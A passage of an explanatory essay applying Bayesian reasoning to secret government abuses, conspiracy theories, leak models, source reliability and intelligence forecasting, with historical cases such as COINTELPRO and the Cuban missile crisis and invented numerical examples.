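Another approach is to ask how high the rate could be without making the clean record surprising. If the chance of an abuse were 7.2% each year, there would be a 5% chance of 40 clean years in a row. Higher rates would make the record even less likely, so 7.2% is the 95% upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of years gives a quick approximation of this bound.

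Both results assume that every abuse comes to light. If only 30% do, a rate of 24% a year would produce known abuses at 7.2% a year, so the same record can't rule out 24%. Here are the results for other shares:

| Share of abuses that come to light | Rule of succession | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.4% | 7.2% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 14% |
| 30% | 7.9% | 24% |
| 10% | 22% | 72% |

An outsider can't tell from the record which row applies, because a service that commits no abuses and one that hides them all have the same clean record. To estimate the share of abuses that comes to light, the outsider needs another source, such as an inspector who examines randomly chosen files, much as a benefit office samples its claims.

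### How long discovery can take

Even abuses that come to light may stay hidden for decades. In 1956 the FBI began a secret programme called COINTELPRO, short for counterintelligence program, to disrupt the American Communist Party. It later extended the programme to civil rights leaders, the Ku Klux Klan, Black nationalist groups and opponents of the Vietnam War. Agents planted informers, forged letters to break up friendships and marriages, and sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that seemed to urge him to kill himself.

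Many activists suspected that the government was infiltrating and undermining them, and *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?* gives their suspicion as an example of a conspiracy theory that later proved true. The first proof came in March 1971, when burglars broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent its files to newspapers. One page carried the word COINTELPRO, which the public did not recognise. Carl Stern, a television reporter, sued for an explanation, and in December 1973 the FBI released the first documents describing the programme, 17 years after it began.

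Other programmes lasted longer. The US Public Health Service began studying Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, in 1932 and left them untreated even after penicillin became available. The study caused a public outcry in 1972. The NSA and its predecessors obtained copies of international telegrams from the cable companies between 1945 and 1975, in a programme called SHAMROCK.

These delays are not a fair sample. A programme that is still secret can't be on the list, so the typical delay may be longer. But Congress strengthened the freedom of information law in 1974 and then set up permanent committees to oversee the intelligence agencies, so similar programmes may become public sooner now.

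Because abuses can take years to come to light, recent years look cleaner than they were. Suppose an abuse has a 5% chance of coming to light in each year after it happens. Twenty years with no known abuse are then only about as informative as eight such years would be if every abuse came out immediately. The delay also weakens the case for using the invented service's record since its reform. If its conduct had not changed, we would expect about nine known bad years since then with immediate discovery, but only about four with the delay. Only one is on record, so the reform may well have helped, but the evidence is much weaker than Akaike's criterion suggested.

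### Do conspiracy theories deserve a low prior?

Someone who accused the FBI in 1965 of forging letters to break up marriages would have been offering a conspiracy theory, in the simple sense of one that explains events by a secret plan. Philosophers disagree about whether such theories deserve a low prior just because they are conspiracy theories. Generalists think one can assess the rationality of conspiracy theories without considering particular ones, and particularists deny this. Dentith and Tsapos trace these names to a 2010 article by Joel Buenting and Jason Taylor.

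Most philosophers who write about conspiracy theories are particularists. Hagen (2022), in *A Bibliography and Brief History of the Philosophy of Conspiracy Theories*, lists himself, Charles Pigden, David Coady, Lee Basham and M R. X. Dentith among them. Dentith (2016), in *Treating Conspiracy Theories Seriously*, says we can judge such theories only one at a time, on their evidence. Basham, in *Conspiracy Theory Particularism, Both Moral and Epistemic, Versus Generalism*, rejects Patrick Stokes's view that a theory is suspect simply because it is a conspiracy theory, because holding that view means deciding the matter before thinking about it.

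Particularists also argue that history supports a higher prior than people usually assume. Coady thinks nobody familiar with American history could doubt that the government regularly runs clandestine operations. Generalists instead look at the record of past conspiracy theories. Harris argues by pessimistic induction that if most of those theories were wrong, the next one probably is too.

The two sides are partly using different reference classes. Suppose 300 of 1,000 allegations of secret government wrongdoing are true. Journalists and official inquiries confirm 270 of the true ones, and people stop calling those conspiracy theories. Of the 730 still called conspiracy theories, only 30 are true.

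| Reference class | Allegations | True | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All allegations when first made | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Allegations that people still call conspiracy theories | 730 | 30 | 4% |

A new allegation that nobody has investigated belongs in the first row, and one that is still unconfirmed after years of investigation belongs in the second. People will be too sceptical of new allegations if they judge them by the old unconfirmed ones, and will believe the old ones too readily if they judge them by COINTELPRO.

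Thorpe and Kallestrup, in *Genuine Generalism*, call the current dispute between generalists and particularists merely verbal, because each side is right given what it means by "conspiracy theory", but they revive a version of it that they consider substantial. Boudry and Napolitano, in *Why We Should Stop Talking about Generalism and Particularism*, want to drop the labels. The positions have moved closer together. Dentith (2022), in *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, accepts that some features of certain conspiracy theories justify suspicion, which amounts to giving a lower prior to a narrower class of theories.

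Bayes' theorem lets us start with a prior from a class and still judge each theory on its evidence. If a theory has a prior of 4% and its evidence has a likelihood ratio of 100, its posterior is 81%. The particularists' warning applies to people who stop at the 4%. But particularists need a prior as well, and known conspiracies don't raise every prior equally. COINTELPRO makes it more likely that the FBI would infiltrate a protest group, but it raises the probability that the FBI blew up a particular building much less.

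### Would someone have talked?

A common argument for a low prior is that large secrets leak. Brian Keeley argued in 1999 that belief in a conspiracy theory becomes less reasonable as time passes and investigators find nothing, because believers have to suppose that more and more people are in on the plot. One of his examples was the theory that the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms had a part in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. He found it impossible to believe that all of its local staff would have kept quiet.

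Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, replies that we can't know the share of conspiracies that come to light, because nobody can count those that haven't. He also doubts that a participant's confession is enough to settle the matter. Lloyd Jowers said that he had played a small part in the murder of Martin Luther King and implicated government agencies. A civil jury agreed, but the government dismissed the story. Hagen offers the case as evidence that a confession may settle nothing, since false confessions are common too, and not as proof of a plot. He adds, following Coady, that a plot can succeed even if it comes out later. This is true but doesn't help anyone decide whether to believe an old, unconfirmed theory.

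The lack of a leak is stronger evidence against an alleged plot when a real one would have been more likely to leak. If 90% of such plots would have come out by now, the lack of a leak divides the odds that the plot is real by ten. If only 30% would have, it lowers those odds by 30%.

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate this chance. Grimes, a physicist, assumed that each of N conspirators has the same small chance p of giving the secret away in a year, by accident or on purpose. The chance that at least one of them does so is then 1 − (1 − p)^N, and he used it as the yearly rate of exposure. If N stays constant, the probability that the secret is out after t years is:

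L = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

The leak rates in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* come from three schemes that had been exposed: the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study and faulty forensic work at the FBI. PRISM, with 30,000 people and six years of secrecy, gave a rate of about 4 in a million per person per year. Tuskegee gave nearly the same, but the FBI case gave about 250 in a million. These are the results for both rates:

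| People in the secret | Out within 10 years (4 in a million) | Out within 40 years (4 in a million) | Out within 10 years (250 in a million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 15% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 79% | 99.99% |

Grimes concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people quickly become untenable. But at the lower leak rate, his model gives such a conspiracy an 85% chance of lasting 40 years. If a theory requires 1,000 officials to have kept a secret that long, their silence is hardly evidence against it. The model works much better against the theory that NASA faked the moon landings. Grimes counted the 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak, and with that many, the secret would almost certainly leak within four years even at the lower rate.

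But a hoax might not need all 411,000. Dentith and Basham both object that institutions are hierarchical, so most staff know little about what their superiors are doing. Fletcher Prouty, the military's liaison with the CIA in the early 1960s, described how planners divided up information so that no single leak would reveal much. The same objection applies to the 30,000 people in the PRISM estimate. If only 1,000 of them knew, each was about 30 times as likely to talk as Grimes calculated. Tuskegee is also an odd example, because its doctors had published their results in medical journals for decades.

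Selection also biases the estimates, because all three schemes had been exposed. Suppose that of ten equally large plots, three come out after six years each and seven are still secret after 40. Someone who sees only the three will estimate one exposure per six years of secrecy, or 17% a year. Counting all ten gives three exposures in 298 years of secrecy, or 1% a year.

Grimes also made a mathematical mistake. His original equations for a shrinking group of conspirators allowed the probability that a secret had already come out to fall over time, which is impossible. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* cites the journalist Martin Robbins, who said the mistake threw off the entire model. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) fixed the equations and said his conclusions still stood because they assumed a constant number of conspirators. That is a fair answer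 to Robbins, but the leak rate is still as uncertain as before. Grimes applied the corrected model to theories about COVID-19 in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, again assuming that conspirators leak independently of one another. In practice, one leak may encourage or deter others.

### The staff one meets

People also disagree about how capable agencies are, and here too they may be generalising from different groups. *EA is underestimating intelligence agencies and this is dangerous*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good, argued that outsiders judge these agencies by the junior and middle-ranking officials they meet, and wrongly assume that the people at the top are equally ineffective. One commenter disagreed. He thought effective altruists shared the agencies' aims, so if the agencies weren't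 investing in them, it was because the agencies were neither very efficient nor very good at thinking long term.

As the post says, the visible staff are a poor sample. Dull or badly run offices lose people faster, so they produce more of the former employees who talk about their work. Suppose 900 people work in weak offices and stay three years on average, while 100 work in strong ones and stay 15. About 300 people a year leave the weak offices and about seven leave the strong ones. The strong offices have 10% of the staff but about 2% of the people who leave.

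This shows that outsiders know little about the top of an agency, not that the people there are competent. The author admits that there is "little good data" apart from policy outcomes and publicly known operations. The commenter's evidence is also weak, since a highly capable agency might ignore effective altruists because it has other priorities. Even if the author is right about the agencies' abilities, a competent agency doesn't necessarily break the law, so the protest group would still need a base rate for unlawful surveillance.

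## Why is evidence about an institution hard to weigh?

Even with an agreed base rate, the protest group would have to decide how far each new piece of evidence should change it. In the cab problem, a court has tested the witness and knows how often she is right, but nobody has run such a test on an intelligence service's press office. Zlotnick's 1972 article on the CIA's trials of Bayes' theorem lists the kinds of evidence that the agency's analysts had trouble with.

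### Old promises and public warnings

In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders said publicly that their growing military aid to Cuba was only for defence. An analyst might have taken this as some evidence against a plan to ship strategic missiles there. But governments change their minds, so such a statement becomes weaker evidence of current policy with every month.

Suppose the analyst starts with even odds, and the assurance is four times as likely if there is no plan as if there is one. The assurance then lowers the probability of a plan to 20%. Suppose also that the government has a 10% chance of reconsidering each month, and is then equally likely to decide for or against a plan. The probability of a plan rises to 34% after six months and 42% after a year.

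Zlotnick thought an analyst could perhaps estimate this rate of decay when first seeing the evidence. Otherwise, the analyst has to recheck from time to time whether old evidence still counts. Either method works if someone has a reasonable idea of how often the government changes course. The problem affects only questions about present or future policy, so a memo from 1965 is as good a guide now as it was then to what the FBI was doing in 1965.

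President Kennedy's statements that year were hard to weigh for a different reason. He warned several times that the United States would take a grave view of strategic missiles in Cuba. An analyst who applied the theorem mechanically would reason that Kennedy was more likely to say this if missiles were coming, and would raise the odds that they were. Kennedy presumably hoped his warnings would lower those odds. Most evidence is a result of the policy the analyst wants to know about, as a symptom is a result of a disease, but these warnings could change the policy.

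The theorem can handle this if the analyst separates what Moscow had planned from what it will do. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Moscow has a plan to ship missiles. Kennedy may have seen signs of a plan, so he issues a warning 60% of the time if there is one and 40% of the time if there is none. A warning makes Moscow drop its plan half the time. Before any warning, the probability that missiles will arrive is 35%, allowing for the chance that a warning will stop them. After a warning, the probability that Moscow had a plan rises to 60%, while the probability that missiles will arrive falls to 30%.

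Those figures take a lot of guessing, so Zlotnick suggested a shortcut. The analyst imagines that the odds were even before the warning and asks what they would be after it. If the answer is 2 to 3, the likelihood ratio is 2/3. He admitted that this "does violence to the spirit of Bayes". The Bayesian method spares analysts from defending their earlier opinions about which hypothesis is true, because they judge only how well the evidence fits each one, but the shortcut makes them argue about the conclusion again.

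Outsiders who investigate an agency can change the evidence they are looking for. If a protest group's lawyer writes to an agency to ask whether it is watching the group, the letter may lead the agency to stop. A later search that finds no sign of surveillance is then poor evidence that there never was any.

### Hypotheses that can explain anything

In Zlotnick's next example, a large country threatens a small neighbour and eventually invades it. Shortly before the invasion, reports arrive that the large country is moving troops to the border. An analyst at the time might have found that these reports hardly changed the odds of an invasion, though in hindsight they look like strong evidence.

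The reason is that "no invasion" is a catch-all hypothesis, so it has no definite likelihood until someone divides it into more specific hypotheses. The large country might be applying extreme pressure without meaning to invade, or it might intend neither. In the table's invented case, threats and military alerts have a 90% chance of appearing under either invasion or pressure, and a 2% chance otherwise. Troop movements have a 90% chance under invasion, 80% under pressure and 5% otherwise.

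| Hypothesis | At the start | After threats and alerts | After troop movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion | 10% | 32% | 36% |
| Extreme pressure only | 20% | 63% | 64% |
| Neither | 70% | 5% | 0.3% |

If the troops had moved before anything else happened, the likelihood ratio for invasion would have been about 4. After the threats and alerts it is only 1.2, because by then a country that isn't planning to invade is almost certainly trying to pressure its neighbour, and it would move troops for that too. To tell an invasion from a bluff, the analyst needs other evidence, such as field hospitals, which an army needs only if it expects casualties.

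But a catch-all hypothesis also makes it easy to cheat. Suppose another analyst starts with 90% for "no invasion" and, whenever evidence counts against it, treats the whole 90% as if it had always meant pressure. The threats then don't change his probabilities, and the troop movements raise the probability of invasion only from 10% to 11%. This is wrong because pressure started at 20%, not 90%. People who judge agencies can make the same mistake in an agency's favor or against it. "The tax office had an innocent reason" and "the tax office is up to something" can each be made to fit nearly any fact, unless whoever proposes them says beforehand which reason or which plot they mean and how probable it is.

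### Five reports or one?

Zlotnick discusses catch-all hypotheses together with items of evidence that aren't independent. An analyst can multiply likelihood ratios only if the items are independent under each hypothesis, meaning that if the hypothesis is true, the arrival of one item doesn't make another more or less likely. Threats and troop movements aren't independent under "no invasion", since both are much more likely if the country is applying pressure. The analyst can remove this kind of dependence by dividing the hypothesis, as in the table.

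Dependence is harder to repair when several reports have a common origin. Suppose the protest group thinks there is a 1% chance that the service has placed an informer among its members. Five newspapers then report that it has, and each report, taken alone, has a likelihood ratio of 3. What the five are worth together depends on how many separate sources the newspapers had:

| Separate sources behind the five reports | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that there is an informer |
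|---|---|---|
| 5 | 243 | 71% |
| 3 | 27 | 21% |
| 2 | 9 | 8% |
| 1 | 3 | 3% |

If five newspapers relied on the same retired official, the last four reports add no evidence to the first. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* defines a source as independent if its report depends only on the fact in question and not on what other sources report. Readers seldom know whether anonymous officials meet this definition, and someone who wants to mislead readers can supply several such officials.

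*From Unreliable Sources*, an essay on intelligence from human informants, recommends tracing each report back to its origin and shows how strong independent agreement can be as evidence. In its example, an informant can't remember a seven-digit code, so an analyst asks him to blurt out any number. His guess alone is nearly worthless. But if a second informant who has had no contact with him blurts out the same number, the probability of a match by chance is 1 in 10 million. The analyst still has to rule out other explanations, such as both men remembering a taxi company's phone number.

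The agreement is such strong evidence because there were 10 million possible answers. The question "Is there an informer?" has only two, so a pair of people guessing at random will agree half the time. The protest group would learn more if two strangers independently named the same member as the informer.

### Stories that seem too unlikely to believe

In 1962 Cuban refugees said they had seen objects near Havana that looked like medium-range missiles. Zlotnick suggests that analysts may have doubted the refugees because they could not believe that Moscow would be foolish enough to put such missiles in Cuba. Evidence that might have changed the analysts' minds therefore had little effect.

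Wariness of an unlikely story is reasonable, and Bayes' theorem already accounts for it through the prior. Suppose an analyst puts the probability of missiles at 10%, and reports from refugees like these generally have a likelihood ratio of 5. The probability should rise to 36%. If he decides that this report must be mistaken because missiles are so unlikely, and cuts the ratio to 1.5, he counts the same doubt twice and gets 14%.

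The remedy is to judge a source before considering its claims. Armies have long used the Admiralty Code for this, which grades a source's reliability from A to F and the credibility of the information from 1 to 6. *From Unreliable Sources* treats these grades as rough versions of the likelihood and the prior, and criticizes the code for listing them side by side instead of combining them. Analysts also reportedly give most sources a B2, a positive but noncommittal grade.

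Analysts can trust a source too much or too little. According to the essay, some intelligence failures occurred because analysts trusted a source and forgot how implausible the story was, as with Iraq's supposed mobile weapons laboratories. In 1973, by contrast, Israeli intelligence ignored human sources who had warned that Egypt planned to attack.

Zlotnick did not think these problems were a reason to reject the theorem. They afflict ordinary analysis "with fine impartiality", he wrote, since an analyst who works only in words also has to deal with stale promises and dubious refugees. The theorem prevents mistakes in combining pieces of evidence, but not in judging each one. He proposed using it as a cross-check, so that analysts re-examine both the calculation and their own conclusion when the two disagree.

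This is a good defence of the theorem, though it understates the risk that a machine will count the same evidence several times. An analyst who hears one rumour five times may suspect that it is all one story, but a machine that multiplies five ratios of 3 will report 71% unless somebody tells it that the reports are not independent.

### Denials and silence

Zlotnick's analysts were watching a foreign government that tried to hide its plans. Outsiders who judge their own government's agencies have a similar problem, because an agency holds most of the records of what it did and decides what to say about them.

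Suppose the protest group starts with a 5% probability that the service is watching it, and asks. The table gives invented likelihoods for several responses:

| Response | Chance if the service is watching | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio for watching | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A standard refusal to confirm or deny, which everyone gets | 100% | 100% | 1 | 5% |
| The press office denies it | 95% | 99% | 0.96 | 4.8% |
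| The press office, which usually denies such claims, won't comment | 5% | 1% | 5 | 21% |
| The director denies it under oath | 50% | 99% | 0.51 | 2.6% |

The press office's denial, like Rettig's in the tax audit case, is almost worthless as evidence, because a guilty service would issue one too. A denial under oath is better evidence because lying would be riskier. Silence can be strong evidence or no evidence, depending on what the agency normally does. If a service refuses to comment on every question, outsiders learn nothing from any one refusal, which gives the service a good reason to refuse every time.

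A service's ordinary denial can't raise the probability that it is guilty if an innocent service would be at least as likely to issue one. Some people therefore make a mistake when they hear such a denial, think "they would say that, wouldn't they", and become more suspicious.

### How much should one trust a source?

The likelihoods in the last table depend on how honest the service is, which the group doesn't know either. In *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments* (2002), the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann used the theorem to study what one can learn from instruments that are not fully reliable. They also applied their approach to witnesses. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) explains how the basic model works.

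In the model, a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser. A reliable source always reports the truth. A randomiser says yes with a fixed probability a, whatever the truth is. If r is the probability that the source is reliable, a yes has this likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = [r + (1 − r) × a] / [(1 − r) × a]

Suppose a former employee says that the service is watching the protest group. The group gives him a 50% chance of being reliable and sets a at 50%, so the likelihood ratio is 0.75 divided by 0.25, or 3. The probability of surveillance rises from 5% to 14%. The group should also revise its trust in him, because his story was unlikely and a randomiser is more likely than a truthful person to tell an unlikely story. Trust falls from 50% to 9%. If other former employees, equally trustworthy and independent of him, then say the same, both figures change again:

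| Former employees who report surveillance | Probability of surveillance | Trust in each of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 50% |
| 1 | 14% | 9% |
| 2 | 32% | 21% |
| 3 | 59% | 39% |
| 4 | 81% | 54% |
| 5 | 93% | 62% |

So a whistleblower whom everybody had good reason to doubt can become credible without saying anything more. In experiments, the psychologist Madsen and colleagues found that people's trust broadly follows this U-shaped path, falling and then recovering. *From Unreliable Sources* objects to raising trust in sources because they agree, since adversaries can flood analysts with false reports that support one another. That objection is fair when the sources might be coordinating, but if they are independent, the recovery follows from Bayes' theorem.

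The model also applies to an agency's denial. Suppose an honest agency tells the truth and a dishonest one always denies everything. A denial then multiplies the odds of guilt by 1 − r, where r is the probability that the agency is honest. Someone who gives the agency a 90% chance of being honest should lower a 5% suspicion to 0.5%, while someone who gives it a 10% chance should lower it only to 4.5%. The denial can't increase trust in the agency, because a dishonest agency would always have issued one.

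Real sources are more complicated than this model allows. It assumes that a reliable source never makes a mistake, so a single contradiction shows that a source is answering at random, and it leaves out sources that systematically lie. Merdes and colleagues compare it with a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson, in which reliability can range from always right to always wrong. People using Olsson's model can identify a liar, but if they start out distrustful enough, they will take every statement, even a true one, as evidence for its opposite. If people update their trust after each report and use the new level to judge the next, as they often have to in practice, their conclusions can also depend on the order of the reports.

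Merdes and colleagues argue that neither model solves the basic problem that people judge a source by whether it agrees with what they already believe. It is better to compare the source's past statements with known outcomes. For an agency, this would mean checking old denials against files it later had to release. Even that check is biased, because people are more likely to force the release of files when they already suspect a lie.

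### Updating without complete trust

Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, study someone who has been told how a piece of evidence came about but isn't sure that the account is true. She gives the stated account a weight τ, her trust in it, and gives the rest to an alternative account of her own:

judged likelihood = τ × likelihood on the stated account + (1 − τ) × likelihood on the alternative

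She then applies Bayes' theorem as usual. The main new result is that, with incomplete trust, rarer evidence is usually worth less than more common evidence with the same likelihood ratio, because its rarity is itself a reason to suspect the alternative. With complete trust, only the ratio matters, so evidence with chances of 20% and 2% is worth as much as evidence with chances of 0.2% and 0.02%.

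For example, a leaked memo suggests that the service is watching the protest group. One explanation is that the memo is genuine, and a genuine memo like this is ten times as likely to leak if the surveillance is real. The other is that somebody forged it, which has a 1% chance of happening whether or not the surveillance is real. The group is 90% confident in the first explanation.

| | Service that leaks often | Service that hardly ever leaks |
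|---|---|---|
| Chance of a genuine leak if it is watching | 20% | 0.2% |
| Chance of a genuine leak if it isn't | 2% | 0.02% |
| Likelihood ratio with complete trust | 10 | 10 |
| Likelihood ratio with 90% trust | 9.5 | 2.4 |

The memo is much weaker evidence against the secretive service, because a forgery is a more likely explanation when real leaks almost never happen. This gives secretive agencies an advantage, since the better they are at preventing leaks, the more reason outsiders have to doubt a real one.

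Noor and Yang cite a 2026 experiment by Saeed in which people updated less, on average, when the evidence was rarer but the likelihood ratio was the same. They also show that limited trust can produce confirmation bias in people who apply Bayes' theorem correctly. Suppose two citizens both suspect that an inspector is less accurate than she claims, but one is confident that the tax office is honest and the other is confident that it is corrupt. The first takes a critical report as a sign that the inspector makes mistakes, and discounts it. The second does the same with a favourable report. On average, both become more confident in their original view.

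This makes it hard to accuse either of them of bias just for dismissing an inspector's findings. But the model only describes the effects of limited trust, not how much trust an inspector deserves. It also assumes that trust in a source stays the same whatever the source claims. In practice, an agency would lose some trust by claiming that its internal reviews never miss anything.

### Three explanations for one act

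All the calculations so far have treated an agency as if it were a person who knows what it is doing and either admits it or lies. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argues that this is how most people explain what governments do, and that it often misleads them. The political scientist Graham Allison set out three models:

- In the rational policy model, a government is a single decision-maker with goals. If it did something, one looks for the goal that the act would have served.
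- In the organisational process model, what a government does is the output of large organisations following standard procedures. The best explanation of what they do today is what they were doing yesterday.
- In the bureaucratic politics model, an act is the result of bargaining among officials with different aims and different amounts of power, and may be something that none of them wanted.

Allison compares this to watching chess moves on a screen without seeing who makes them. Most viewers would assume that one player was trying to win. After several games, they might suspect that separate groups each controlled some of the pieces and moved them by fixed routines, or that several players were bargaining over each move.

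The attack on Pearl Harbor shows how much the choice of model matters. By 7 December 1941 the commander of the US Pacific Fleet had received a war warning and knew that Japanese embassies had orders to destroy their code machines and secret papers. Someone who thinks of the Navy as one competent, honest person would expect the fleet to have left the harbour and aircraft to be patrolling the island, but neither had happened. Allison writes that the rational policy model then leaves only mass incompetence or a conspiracy as explanations. But the Navy did on 7 December what it had done on the 6th, which was nearly what it had done on the 5th. An idle fleet is poor evidence of a plot because, although it is very unlikely if the Navy acted like one alert person, it is quite likely if the organisation was following its routine.

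The three models are a way to divide the catch-all hypothesis that an agency had some reason other than malice. Suppose the intelligence service opens a file on the protest group the day after the group insults a minister. It might have done so to punish the group. It might open a file on every group that announces a large march. Or a regional office might have wanted more cases to defend its budget, and headquarters might have given in. With invented starting probabilities of 10%, 70% and 20%, the evidence works like this:

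| Explanation | At the start | Chance of a file opened that day | After learning the date | Chance that 40 other marching groups got files that day | After learning about the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate punishment | 10% | 50% | 48% | 5% | 10% |
| Routine | 70% | 5% | 33% | 60% | 82% |
| Internal bargaining | 20% | 10% | 19% | 10% | 8% |

The date alone makes punishment the most likely explanation, but the other 40 files bring its probability back to where it started. An outsider who sees only her own group's file usually won't have the evidence from the other 40. Allison warns against looking for subtle plans in the details of what governments do, because routines produce most of those details.

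Leaders may also have little control over those routines. Franklin Roosevelt said that trying to change anything in the Navy was like punching a feather bed, which ends up just as it was. So evidence about what a minister wanted may have a lower likelihood ratio than it seems. A minister who hates the protesters makes surveillance more likely, but by less than if the service did whatever he wished.

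A routine isn't necessarily innocent, though. Somebody decided that large marches would trigger a file, perhaps because the government's opponents hold most of them. In that case, the evidence about the 40 groups clears the official who opened the file but doesn't explain why the rule exists. The models also overlap, since bargaining produces rules and leaders choose among routines. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a review of the 1999 edition of the book that grew out of Allison's work, the historian Barton Bernstein contends that the book still left some of the conceptual problems unresolved. For an outsider, the models are most useful as a list of explanations to consider before calculating a likelihood ratio.

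### Can an agency have a mind of its own?

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defend the practice that Allison criticised. They argue that some organised groups really are agents, with beliefs and aims that can't be reduced to those of their members. List's *Three kinds of collective attitudes* distinguishes these "corporate" attitudes from summaries of what individuals think, such as opinion polls.

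The argument starts from a problem with majority voting. Suppose a panel of three officials must decide whether the service should watch the protest group. It should do so only if the group is planning violence and surveillance would be lawful.

| Official | Is the group planning violence? | Would surveillance be lawful? | Should the service watch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
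| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each official's views are consistent. That does no harm in a poll, but a panel that has to act and give reasons can't accept both premises and reject what follows from them. One solution is to vote only on the premises and derive the decision from them. The panel then orders surveillance even though two of its three members oppose surveillance. An outsider who relied on the members' opinions about surveillance would have predicted the wrong decision. She would have done better to ask which premises the panel had accepted as a body and what decision followed from them.

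An agency that has to keep its decisions consistent may be easier to predict as a single agent than as a collection of people. International relations scholars have made the same simplification for whole states, as in game-theoretic models of the Cold War.

Moen replies in *Redundant Group Agency* that members often have a reason to misstate their beliefs, and that treating their group as an agent then doesn't help explain or predict what it does. In the example, official B believes the group is planning violence but doesn't want unlawful surveillance. If the panel votes on the premises, B can prevent surveillance by voting no on violence as well. The panel will then find, by two votes to one, that the group isn't planning violence, although two of the panel's three members believe it is.

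An outsider who took this finding as the panel's honest view would misread the evidence about the protesters, and would predict the panel's decisions badly if the law changed. Once surveillance became clearly lawful, B would have no reason to keep voting no, and the panel would reverse its finding without learning anything new about the protesters. To predict this reversal, the outsider would need to know what B wanted, which she could not learn from the panel's published reasons.

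## Can useful probabilities be given for what a government will do?

Predicting the invented panel meant considering only three officials and two questions. A real government can do things nobody anticipated, and its decision may have no close precedent. Some economists conclude that a probability for such a decision is only a feeling written as a percentage. Their opponents point to records of thousands of forecasts, many of which turned out well.

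### The objection in principle

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished three kinds of probability. The first can be calculated, like the chance of rolling a six with a fair die. The second has to come from records, such as an insurer's count of how many similar houses burned. Knight called the third kind estimates, for which there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". His example is a manufacturer who is deciding whether to enlarge his factory and can't find enough similar cases to count because his situation is so unusual. Economists now call this Knightian uncertainty.

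People can plan around a known rate when an event happens many times. Champagne makers know roughly what share of their bottles will burst, so they treat the loss as an ordinary cost. A benefit office can treat fraud in much the same way. But a protest group that wonders whether a new government will ban it faces a single decision, so it can't average the outcome over many cases.

A second objection comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book is a foundation of the theory that people should give probabilities to everything. Savage proved that anyone whose choices are consistent, in a sense he defined, acts as though she had a probability for every possibility. But Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reports that Savage thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use the theory outside a small world, one in which a person can consider in advance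 everything she might learn. In Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), Savage's son quotes his father's explanation that the theory follows the proverb "Look before you leap", while the opposite approach is to cross each bridge when you come to it.

Suppose the protest group's lawyer thinks there is a 1% chance that the intelligence service has an informer in the group, and says that a certain kind of leaked memo would raise this to 50%. This requires such a memo to be 99 times as likely to appear if there is an informer as if there isn't (a likelihood ratio of 99). If she also says it is only ten times as likely, her opinions conflict and she has to change one. In a small world she could check her opinions like this for every memo that might turn up. In a large world, something will happen that she never considered, and Binmore argues that it would then be foolish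 not to think again. He also notes that someone whose opinions are consistent enough to satisfy all of Savage's axioms could still be wrong about nearly everything.

John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, made a popular version of the case in their book *Radical Uncertainty*. The title refers to uncertainty about events whose causes we understand too poorly to know the probabilities, according to NYU Stern's *Radical Uncertainty*, a summary of the book. Their main example is President Obama's decision in 2011 to raid a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might have been living. Kay recounts in *The Point Of Probabilities* that the leader of the CIA team was 95% certain that bin Laden was there. Most of the others said about 80%, and some said 40% or even 30%. Obama later complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". Kay and King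 would rather begin by asking "What is going on here?", according to Next Big Idea Club's *Radical Uncertainty*.

That is a good question to begin with, and analysts ask it when they divide "no invasion" into more specific hypotheses. But Obama still had to choose between raiding the compound and waiting. A raid that makes sense if bin Laden is probably there might not make sense if he almost certainly isn't, so Obama had to judge how likely it was that bin Laden was there. The objection raises doubt about whether numbers improve that judgment.

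Knight accepted that nothing is absolutely unique, and that where situations are too different to group, one can instead group the "decisions of the same man in all sorts of situations". An analyst's probabilities can therefore be tested by counting how often events happen when the analyst gives them a 70% chance, even though nobody can count how often governments in exactly the same position go to war. The test needs many forecasts, and the CIA's early trials had very few.

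### Six analysts and a war that did not happen

Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969, and in August several intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably launch a major attack on China within a month. Fisk, in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, describes how the CIA used the scare to test Bayes' theorem on a live question. On 30 August, six senior analysts from six of its offices gave their probabilities of an attack in September:

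| Analyst | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an attack | 20% | 85% | 40% | 25% | 35% | 20% |

The people who gave these estimates may not all have been answering the same question. Fisk variously describes the hypothesis as an attempt to destroy China's nuclear capabilities, the start of an offensive, and a nuclear attack. A nuclear attack is much less likely than an attack of any kind, so differences in wording could account for part of the gap between 20% and 85%.

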